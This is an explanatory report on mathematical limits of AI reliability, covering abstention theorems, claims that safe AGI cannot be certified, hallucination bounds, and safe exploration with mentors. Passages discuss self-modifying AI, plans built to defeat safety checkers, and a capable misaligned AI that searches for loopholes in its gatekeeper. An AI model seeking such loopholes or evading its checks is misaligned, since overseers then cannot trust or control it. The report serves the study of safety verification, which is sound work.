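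If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time, but calibration requires more than 25%. If p is below 0.5 but above zero, the program halts at least 99% of the time, but calibration allows less than 75%. If p is exactly 0.5, the program usually keeps testing forever and halts at most 10% of the time, but calibration requires at least 25%. So p must be zero, which means the program halts at least 99% of the time and the system never outputs "halts".

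Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always abstains on this program. That is slightly too strong, because their cases rule out only the answer "halts". Under their definition, a calibrated system could output "does not halt" up to 26% of the time. It still cannot give the right answer, so allowing a margin of error does not avoid the problem.

### How much a sound system must leave unanswered

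Imamura proves a limit on coverage for any consistent theory of arithmetic strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply. Such a theory proves some statements, refutes others (that is, proves their negations), and leaves the rest unsettled. No program can always finish while answering Yes to everything the theory proves and No to everything it refutes, even if it may abstain on the unsettled statements.

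Imamura derives the result from a classical theorem, but a short direct argument also works. Suppose such a program F existed. We could write a program D that takes the code of any program p and gives F the statement "p, run on its own code, outputs 1". D outputs 0 if F answers Yes, and 1 if F does anything else. Now suppose D runs on its own code. If F answers Yes, D outputs 0. The theory can refute the statement by going through D's calculation step by step, so F should have answered No. If F answers No or abstains, D outputs 1. The theory can then prove the statement, so F should have answered Yes.

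People can use an ordinary proof to settle the questions that F gets wrong or leaves open in this argument. A program with no time limit can settle them too, by searching through all possible proofs until it finds one for or against the statement. If the theory neither proves nor refutes the statement, the search never ends. A time limit would end it, but the program would then abstain on some questions that it would have answered given more time.

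Some subjects have no such limit. Imamura's examples are arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and the algebra of the real numbers. For each of these, a program can in principle correctly answer every question the theory settles. But a system that could discuss only these subjects would be very narrow.

To be sound, a system with general competence must therefore sometimes abstain. None of these theorems rules out a system that correctly answers 99.99% of the questions people ask and abstains on the rest. Such a system would fail Panigrahy and Sharan's strict test for human-level reasoning, but they acknowledge that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

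### Claims that safe general AI cannot be certified

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) draw much stronger conclusions in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems on the limits of AI. They write that results like Gödel's and Turing's "deny 100%-guarantees for security". They treat the impossibility of containing a superintelligence, and of verifying software and intelligent agents, as consequences of Rice's theorem.

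Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right verdict on every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. Yampolskiy's own *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that Alfonseca and colleagues' proof works "only for arbitrary programs". By Gödel's theorem, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. But the designers of a system choose which program to run, and they can choose one that they know how to prove safe. A plan with no instruction that could open the safe will never open it, however complicated the rest of the plan is. People have also proved much more useful properties of large programs, including compilers.

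Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some of the theorems in their survey are too specific or have hidden assumptions. One is a proof that humanity cannot safely control a superior intelligence. They point out that the proof applies only to an AI that takes its orders literally, and only to orders that lead to a self-referential paradox. The same proof would show that nobody can control another person or themselves.

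*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, makes a different argument, about systems that change. It accepts that people can certify one fixed, finite system but argues that they cannot certify a general one. One of its two reasons is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every property, whether the property holds across all possible finite machines. But an operator needs a proof only for the machines on which the system will run.

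The other reason is that a general AI might rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will alter its safety status. He concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after the change.

That conclusion does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it eventually gives an output for every input. The change makes it run forever on every input except 0. This turns every safe program into an unsafe one, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the next one will not be. The only undecidable question in the example is whether the program is safe now. The conclusion may hold for other rules of self-modification, but designers could avoid those rules by allowing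 a change only if it comes with a proof that the new program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and objects that the system would have to forgo safe changes that are too hard to prove safe, but the guarantee would still hold.

He also proves that any checker that tests a program on only finitely many inputs can miss a violation on another input, like the tester with the sealed adding box in the first section. However, he assumes that every checker that finishes works this way. A checker that reads code can cover infinitely many inputs with one short proof. For example, it can prove that a program that doubles a whole number always outputs an even number.

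Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that no fixed verifier can certify all policy-compliant behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. As in Legg's theorem, complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The paper proves that, beyond some level n, no statement of the form "this behaviour complies with the policy and has a complexity above n" can be proved. The difficulty comes entirely from the claim about complexity, since the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that such claims are unprovable for large n.

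It is possible to prove that a behaviour complies with a policy without proving how complex the behaviour is. Suppose behaviours are encoded as strings of 0s and 1s, and the policy requires the string to begin with 0. Half of all strings comply, including some that are enormously complex, and a verifier can certify each of them by reading its first digit. This policy satisfies the paper's assumptions but contradicts its conclusion. Hasan also recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, which is sensible but useful only if such proofs exist.

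Yao (2025) makes the most sweeping claim in *The Alignment Trap*, arguing that making AI safe through machine learning is a logical contradiction. According to Yao, we use machine learning because we cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, yet teaching a system those rules would require examples that only a complete list could give us. This argument assumes that a learner must see examples covering every part of a rule. A learner whose assumptions are true can generalise from far fewer, like the one in the previous section that worked out a straight line from two points.

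Yao also offers theorems. The one about verification shows that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This means that a single counterexample is enough to show that a system is unsafe, and that the problem is as hard as any other with this property. No known method solves all such problems quickly, but the problem is decidable, so the theorem does not make verification impossible, and many individual cases may be easy.

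Another of Yao's theorems is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible neural networks of a given design, so a randomly chosen network would have no chance of being safe. The proof assumes that a small change to a safe network's internal settings can always make it unsafe. That is true of a network on the edge of being unsafe, but one whose outputs are all well within the safe range will stay safe if the change is small enough. Yao also sampled 50,000 simple decision rules at random and found that 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%. Low-hazard rules were therefore rare in this sample, but they did not have measure zero.

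### Rare cases and deliberate ones

Pérez-Acle also measured how often hard cases turn up by chance, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden operation, usually almost at once. A simple test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed the operation by then. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the test wrongly permitted 30.2% after 8 steps, 2.9% after 16 and 0.2% after 32. With 64 steps it missed two programs, and with 128 or more it missed none.

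For the confidentiality rule, running the test for longer did not remove all the errors. After 1,024 steps, the test rejected 5,433 programs that complied with the rule, and after 4,096 steps it rejected 5,434. Each of these programs published the same endless report whichever secret it had, but its speed depended on the secret, so one copy was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

These rates apply to random strings of instructions. Programs that people or AI systems write on purpose are very different, and many run for millions of steps before they do anything important. Pérez-Acle warns that other kinds of programs would give other rates. Some hard cases are also not self-referential. The Goldbach plan does not refer to a gatekeeper, and it passed every test up to a million steps. A similar plan based on the false claim that every square is less than one million was caught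 at step 1,001.

A low rate of exceptions among random programs also offers little protection against an opponent who looks for them. Yao argues that a highly capable AI with the wrong goals would be such an opponent, because it would search for the inputs and loopholes that best served its goals. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, more tentatively, that as AI systems become more general, programs that call the system checking them may become plausible.

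How much damage such an opponent could do depends on whether the gatekeeper may abstain. Pérez-Acle wrote a plan against each of four sound checkers. Each plan searched for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of the plan's safety, and would open the safe if it found any. No checker certified its plan, and none of the plans opened the safe in 100,000 steps. A gatekeeper loses very little by refusing such plans, because a program that opens the safe once it is certified not to has no practical use. But if a fast checker must give a verdict on every plan, anyone who has its code can write a plan that it will get wrong.

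## Theorems on error rates when learning from examples

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the same method of building a task to defeat a given program to prove that every computable language model errs on some inputs. Suzuki and colleagues' proof that such errors can be as rare as desired is compatible with this theorem, which concerns only claim (a), that a system errs on some input, and not how often.

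### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input text, and suppose that a function f gives the only correct output for each input. They list the models as h₀, h₁, h₂, …, with a separate entry for every stage of each model's training, and list all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. They then choose f so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s output on s₀, f(s₁) differs from the outputs of both h₀ and h₁ on s₁, and so on. Each model hₙ is therefore wrong about every input from sₙ onwards, which is all but finitely many inputs. One such list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all current language models.

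However, a program can compute f(sᵢ) by running the first i + 1 models on the list and giving an output that differs from all of theirs. That program is never wrong about f, though it can't be on the list. The theorem also counts "I don't know" as an error, because each input has only one correct output. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because the formal world they define is part of the real one. The result does mean that every model fails to reproduce some function, but it doesn't show that anyone will ever ask about that function.

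Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which there is a single specification on which every computable language model errs for infinitely many inputs. No slower program can do better. Even with this specification, a very simple learner, which they call Rote Memorizer, can have an arbitrarily low error rate. It stores the training answers to short inputs, repeats them when those inputs recur, and outputs an empty text for everything else. Only finitely many texts are shorter than a given length, so a table can hold acceptable answers to all of them, even if no program could work those answers out. The learner still errs on infinitely many longer inputs, but such inputs are rare.

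The proof assumes that training and later inputs are independent draws from the same source, and that every training answer is acceptable. Under these assumptions the error rate falls towards zero as the data grow, but we can say in advance how much data guarantees a given error rate only if we also know how quickly long inputs become rare.

The amount of data needed is enormous. Let u be the share of inputs longer than n characters, and let K be the size of the alphabet raised to the power n + 1. Suzuki and colleagues show that if u is less than half the target error rate, (K/u) × ln(K/2u) examples are enough. Suppose the alphabet has 27 characters, the target is 1%, and only 0.4% of inputs are longer than 20 characters. The formula then gives about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other method needs much less data. They present the theorem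 as a reply to Xu and colleagues rather than as a practical method, and conclude that learners should rely on stronger assumptions about language.

### Noise and sample size

In many tasks, the same input can have different correct answers on different occasions. Suppose a clinic records only patients' ages and temperatures, and 93% of patients with a certain record recover without treatment. The best prediction for these patients is that they will recover, and it is wrong 7% of the time. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error averaged over all inputs, which is the average of 1 − max_y P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer to input x.

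The Bayes error is the lowest error rate a system can achieve if it must always answer and has only the given information. If a clinic uses a system to predict which patients will recover, adding a blood test might reduce the Bayes error by separating those who will recover from those who won't. The clinic could also let the system abstain on uncertain cases. But if every case has some uncertainty, a system that must never err can't answer any of them.

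If there is no noise, more data can reduce the error rate as far as we like. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard way to prove this, later known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). A PAC result establishes that, with probability at least 1 − d, the learned rule has an error rate of at most e, where d covers the chance that the training sample was unrepresentative.

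Suppose that a learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is always right, and that it picks any rule that fits all m training examples. A rule with an error rate above e gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − e, so it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em). There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × exp(−em). This is no more than d if

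m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d))/e.

With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules and d = 0.01, an error rate of 1% needs about 7,400 examples, and an error rate of one in a million needs about 74 million. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy. At a 1% error rate, reducing d from 0.01 to one in a billion only raises the number of examples from about 7,400 to about 9,000. But since m is proportional to 1/e, this formula gives no finite number of examples for e = 0.

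There is a partial way around this when the inputs are limited. If every possible input has a probability of at least one in a million, a rule with an error rate below one in a million must be right about all of them. But there is still a probability of up to d that the sample was misleading, so in this report's terms a PAC result is a bound and not a guarantee.

The formula also gives very pessimistic estimates for large models. A network with a billion 16-bit settings can represent up to 2^(16 billion) rules, so by the formula, about 1.1 trillion examples are enough to reach an error rate of 1%. The network may need far fewer if the task has a simple pattern. The formula also assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect, which nobody can check for a task like answering any question in English.

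### Why language models make up facts

Language models first learn to predict text from a large collection, a stage called pretraining. This produces a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions and give better answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make certain errors even if its training text contains none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the latest version of their work.

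"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. The paper divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, containing |V| and |E| texts. The training text comes from a distribution p that never produces errors, and the model has its own distribution p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it produces is in E.

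They then turn the model into a classifier for a test called "Is it valid?". Half of the test's texts come from p and are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise labels it an error. If err_iiv is the share of texts the classifier gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the texts above the 1/|E| threshold.

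The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false text, that text adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv but at least twice as much to err, because the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. If it rejects valid texts, a calibrated model must still give texts below the threshold the same total probability as p does. Valid texts below the threshold each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of this total. The rest must go to false texts.

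For example, suppose the texts are statements of 1,000 people's birthdays, p mentions each person equally often, and the model has learned 800 of the dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. When the model mentions one of the other 200 people, it picks any of the 365 dates with equal probability. Each of those statements has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. This makes err_iiv 0.1. The model is calibrated, so δ = 0, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 0.0027, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%.

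The model could avoid all errors by mentioning only the 800 people whose birthdays it knows. But it would then give those statements a total probability of 1, while p gives them 0.8, so δ would be 0.2 and the inequality would no longer imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold would improve the model's predictions of its training text. Pretraining therefore tends to produce a small δ in a model flexible enough to make this adjustment.

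Nobody knows exactly which facts a model has failed to learn, but a method that Turing devised can estimate how many are missing. If someone has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only ones of their species that person saw, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may remember them perfectly.

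This result assumes that the facts follow no pattern. With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 19.3% for ten billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about 20%, so the minimum is nearly exact for large datasets.

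An earlier theorem, published by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in 2024, did not allow for questions or abstention. The new theorem does, and it still holds if the training text often contains "I don't know". A calibrated model learns to output both "I don't know" and dates about as often as each appears in the text, so it gives dates even for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

Suzuki and colleagues' result is consistent with this one. As more training data are drawn from a source with a fixed set of facts, the share of facts that appear only once eventually falls towards zero, and so does the minimum error rate. Country capitals appear so often in training data that models rarely get them wrong. But new people are always being born, and an obituary may be the only text that mentions someone's date of birth.

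*Innovation* (2026) shows that a large dataset does not prevent errors if the model keeps producing statements outside it. The paper assumes that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Under those assumptions, a model must make errors at a rate comparable to the rate at which it produces statements it has not seen. The second assumption does not hold for subjects with learnable patterns. A model that has learned to add, for example, can produce correct sums that were not in its training data.

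Limited memory can also cause errors. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a system that must judge whether statements are facts but lacks the memory to store every fact exactly. They prove that even with perfect data, the most efficient use of that memory makes the system highly confident in some false statements. A Bloom filter, a compact way of storing a set, works similarly. It recognises everything in the set but also accepts a small share of other items. With 10 bits per stored item, that share can't be much below one in 1,000 when the set is a tiny part of all the possibilities. Guo and Li's system could still avoid errors by storing fewer facts exactly and abstaining on the rest, though it would then cover fewer facts.

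Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors that a better model could avoid. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "was completely out of", it makes the same prediction whether the sentence should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of". If half of the sentences are about a woman and half about a man, any trigram model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence can avoid these errors.

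A more recent example is counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

### Experiments with abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because further training can teach a model to abstain. In an article on OpenAI's website, they say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody could answer some questions, but that a model can say "I don't know" to those. That is true, but it doesn't show how many questions such a model could still answer.

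The *Nature* article reports an experiment on this. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave four of the best models at the time 4,326 short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, then checked whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results with and without this check, calculated from the published scores.

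| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but none of the models came close to zero errors. With the check, 13% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave were still wrong, and 37% of the answers Claude Opus 4.5 gave. A wrong answer passes the check if the model makes the same mistake twice. All four models also lost some correct answers, so they would score lower with the check if they were ranked by accuracy alone.

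Kalai and colleagues then told the models the scoring rule. The check now improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

The wording of a question can greatly change how often a model abstains. In the ordinary version of the test, GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and wrong 20.8% of the time, while the older o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was right 21.8% of the time, slightly more often than o4-mini at 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%.

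### Learning without any errors

Some learners that can abstain provably never err. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) describes one that learns from a teacher who breaks a complicated concept into simpler ones and teaches one in each lesson. "Reliably" means that the learned program is never wrong, though it may output "I don't know", and "usefully" means that it rarely does so. Reliability matters because each lesson builds on earlier ones, so an unnoticed error in the first could cause errors in all the rest.

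A simple example shows how such learning is possible. Suppose a glue holds below some threshold temperature between 0°C and 100°C and fails above it. Engineers test the glue at 999 temperatures picked uniformly at random. It holds in every test up to 61.3°C and fails in every test from 61.5°C upwards. The learner can then output "holds" up to 61.3°C, "fails" from 61.5°C upwards, and "I don't know" in between, and it will never be wrong.

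On average, the nearest test on each side is about 0.1% of the range away from the true threshold, so the learner abstains on about 0.2% of the range. If it had to answer every question, it could guess that the threshold was halfway between the two nearest tests, and it would then be wrong on about 0.05% of the range.

The learner keeps every candidate rule that fits all the examples and answers only when these rules agree. The true rule is one of them, so a unanimous answer must be right. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied this method as "perfect" selective classification. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains that no method guaranteed never to err can answer a larger share of inputs. If two of the remaining rules disagree about an input, either could be true, so any answer might be wrong.

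Unlike a PAC result, this guarantee holds even when the sample is unlucky, which only makes the learner abstain more. But it holds only if the true rule is among the candidates and the examples are correct.

**The true rule is not among the candidates.** Suppose the glue also fails in a narrow band between 30.00°C and 30.05°C. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 999 tests falls in this band, in which case the learner would wrongly predict that the glue holds there.

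**Some examples are wrong.** If someone records a failure at 20°C by mistake, no threshold fits all the tests, so the learner can tell that something is wrong. A mistake near the threshold is harder to notice. If someone records the failure at 61.5°C as a success, the learner will say "holds" for some temperatures at which the glue fails. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, study learning when the examples are noisy or no candidate rule is perfect. They show that, under certain conditions, a learner that may abstain can match the best candidate rule on the inputs it answers. But the best candidate may still be wrong, and the method requires a search that is often infeasible.

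Distribution shift reduces the learner's coverage if only the inputs change. For example, if customers start using the glue mostly at 61.4°C, the learner will abstain most of the time but still make no errors. Distribution shift can cause errors if the right answers change too. If the manufacturer changes the recipe and the threshold drops to 50°C, the learner will be wrong about every temperature between 50°C and 61.3°C.

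**There are too many candidate rules.** The engineers could allow for the narrow band by adding rules in which the glue also fails in one band, of any width, below the threshold. But such a band could lie between any two neighbouring tests, so the learner could never say "holds" at an untested temperature. If the engineers can assume that any band is at least 1°C wide, the learner regains almost all of its coverage, because there is only about a 4% chance of a gap that wide between neighbouring tests. A learner that allows every possible rule must abstain on every unseen input, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

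Coverage also depends on who chooses the inputs. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes the "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) framework, in which a learner must make no wrong predictions, however the inputs are chosen. The learner finds out the right answer each time it abstains, and the aim is to limit how often it abstains. Someone who kept asking about temperatures between the nearest success and failure could make the glue learner abstain forever.

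Under this standard, a learner may have to abstain far more often than it would otherwise make mistakes. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, a learner that may make mistakes can answer with the majority of the surviving rules. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the examples. A KWIK learner answers only if all the surviving rules agree. An abstention may eliminate just one rule, so the learner may have to abstain up to 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 times, or about 10³⁰. But the limit of 100 mistakes doesn't determine when they will happen, which matters if a single mistake could be irreversible. Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, an article on AI alignment, says that it is hard to prove that KWIK learning works for anything more complicated than a small set of candidate predictors or a class of linear ones.

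Nobody has a set of candidate rules for general question answering that is certain to include the correct rule and small enough to give useful coverage. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment is a rough substitute that compares two answers from the same model instead of all the rules that fit the data. Agreement between the two answers is evidence that they are right, but not proof.

### Valid output and breadth

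A system that writes text can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a model of this called language generation in the limit. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang describe and extend it in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026). A "language" here is an infinite set of strings, which could represent all valid statements. An opponent picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output an unrevealed string from that language. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

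For example, suppose each language consists of the multiples of some whole number, and the opponent has revealed 12, 18 and 30. That whole number could be 1, 2, 3 or 6. An algorithm that outputs 42, a multiple of 6, is right in all four cases, so it doesn't need to know which language the opponent picked. But if the language is the even numbers, the multiples of 6 are only a third of it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for any countable collection of languages (one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This was surprising because, for many such collections, no algorithm can work out which language the opponent picked. However, success in the limit means only that errors eventually stop. A user can't tell from this when the last error has occurred, so there is no guarantee that the next output is correct.

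Their algorithm can also end up producing a vanishingly small share of the language. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found an algorithm that produces at least half of the language, in a long-run sense, for every countable collection of languages. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat the opponent's examples, which may make up the other half. Other definitions of breadth give more pessimistic results. Kalai and colleagues cite theorems showing that, for many collections, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

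Panigrahi and colleagues let an algorithm make infinitely many errors, as long as they are a limited share of its outputs in the long run. For every error rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no algorithm can achieve a lower one. For one collection, every algorithm has some language and some order of examples for which it never produces a valid string. They also construct collections with any chosen minimum error rate and any chosen maximum breadth up to one half. For these collections, tolerating more errors does not increase the maximum breadth.

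The error rate can be misleading if an algorithm is allowed to repeat itself. If it outputs the same valid string 99 times for every new invalid one, its error rate is 1%, but almost all of the different strings it produces are invalid. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore also study algorithms that are not allowed to repeat themselves, and again find collections with every possible minimum error rate.

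All collections with a minimum error rate above zero are uncountable, since algorithms can succeed with finitely many errors on countable ones. There are only countably many computer programs, so a collection is countable if each of its languages has a program that recognises it. Irreducible error rates therefore arise only in collections that include languages no program can recognise. Suzuki and colleagues point out that an irreducible error rate could still occur in practice, because nothing guarantees that a program could compute which real-world answers are acceptable.

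## Theorems on agents that learn by acting

The learners in the previous section can make an error and carry on, because a wrong answer to one question does not stop them from answering the next one correctly. An agent, a system that acts repeatedly and observes the results, has a harder problem. Its actions change its situation, it cannot undo some of them, and it may find out that an action is fatal only by taking it.

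A trap is a state from which an agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Regret is how much more reward an agent would have earned by following the best policy (rule for choosing actions) from the start. Researchers usually look for agents whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An agent that falls into a trap early can't achieve this, because at every later step it earns less than the best policy would have.

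### Two identical buttons

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments with their actions swapped to show that no agent can be sure of avoiding traps without further information. For example, suppose a robot has to press either a red button or a blue one. One button earns it a point in each of the next 100 rounds and the other destroys it, but nothing indicates which is which.

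If the robot presses red with probability p, its chance of destruction is p if red is fatal and 1 − p if blue is fatal. These chances average 1/2, so no robot can get below 1/2 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, every robot has a 1/2 chance of destruction and an expected regret of 50 points. More computing power doesn't help, and the robot can learn which button is fatal only by pressing one.

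If the robot is allowed to press neither button, it can guarantee its survival by doing so. But it then earns nothing, so its regret is 100 points, twice that of a robot that tosses a coin. A safer robot can therefore have higher regret. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves a similar point for a problem in which a controller must control a single quantity without knowing exactly how the system responds. A controller's regret can grow as slowly as we like while its worst deviation has no upper limit, and the controller with the smallest worst-case deviation can have regret that grows in proportion to time.

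Most theorems about learning agents avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that someone regularly resets the agent to its starting state. With resets, the robot would lose at most one round. But Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments never restart, and they may change over time or depend on everything the agent has done. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, it is certain to end up performing as well as possible from its current position. An agent in a trap can meet this standard, since no policy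 would do better from there.

Even so, the standard requires endless exploration. Suppose an agent has pulled a lever 20 times with poor results and will never pull it again. Some computable environment has behaved exactly like the real one so far but would give the maximum reward forever after a 21st pull. The agent would always fall short in that environment, so to be sure of doing well in every environment, it must pull the lever infinitely often. The same is true of any sequence of actions that a program could specify, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

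Suppose one of these sequences has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts, a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000, and no chance of surviving infinitely many. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent is certain either to cause its own destruction or to reach a point where it has no recognisable opportunity left to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself.

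The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a course could stop exploring. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that only have to approach the best performance on average over time.

These theorems are about an extreme standard of learning. An agent could be competent at a very wide range of tasks without testing every possibility. One of the researchers recalls that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he sensibly never tried it.

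AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to it never giving a reward. At the start, trying the second action has an expected value of about 0.59, so it is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent keeps choosing the first action and never discovers the change if the second starts giving rewards at step 200.

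### Agents that ask a mentor

Someone who knew which button was safe could solve the robot's problem with a single demonstration. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It acts for itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might have taken the same action. It removes hypotheses that become very unlikely, so it runs a small risk of removing the true one.

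Kosoy's bound on regret, which is measured from 0 to 1, shrinks as the agent plans further ahead. Planning 10,000 times as far ahead cuts the bound to a tenth, while the agent hands only about ten times as many decisions to the advisor. However, having 100 times as many hypotheses raises the bound more than 1,000-fold, and the agent would have to plan over a trillion times as far ahead to offset that. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, whereas a generally competent agent will rarely meet exactly the same situation twice.

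Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that works in any computable environment. It asks a mentor to choose its actions when it expects to learn a lot from watching. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. But only its exploration is safe, because it may still judge a fatal action harmless when it acts on its own beliefs.

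*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers its models of the world from most to least probable, keeping them until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It asks a mentor for help if every option could be worthless, or if the mentor seems likely to do much better.

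For any disaster that is simple enough to compute, one of the agent's models matches the real world until the disaster happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no evidence can count against this model more than against the true one. If β is high enough, the agent probably never drops the model, and it avoids the disaster because the worst-case reward after it is zero. This holds even if the designers never thought of the disaster.

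The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given disaster is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the agent's initial probability for the true model and c is the ratio of its initial probability for the disaster model to w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, β must be 99.999999999% to bring the bound to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the agent watch the mentor first, which could make w much larger.

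Their theorem does not cover disasters that have already happened once or that the mentor causes. They also give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the calculations are infeasible unless the set of models is very simple.

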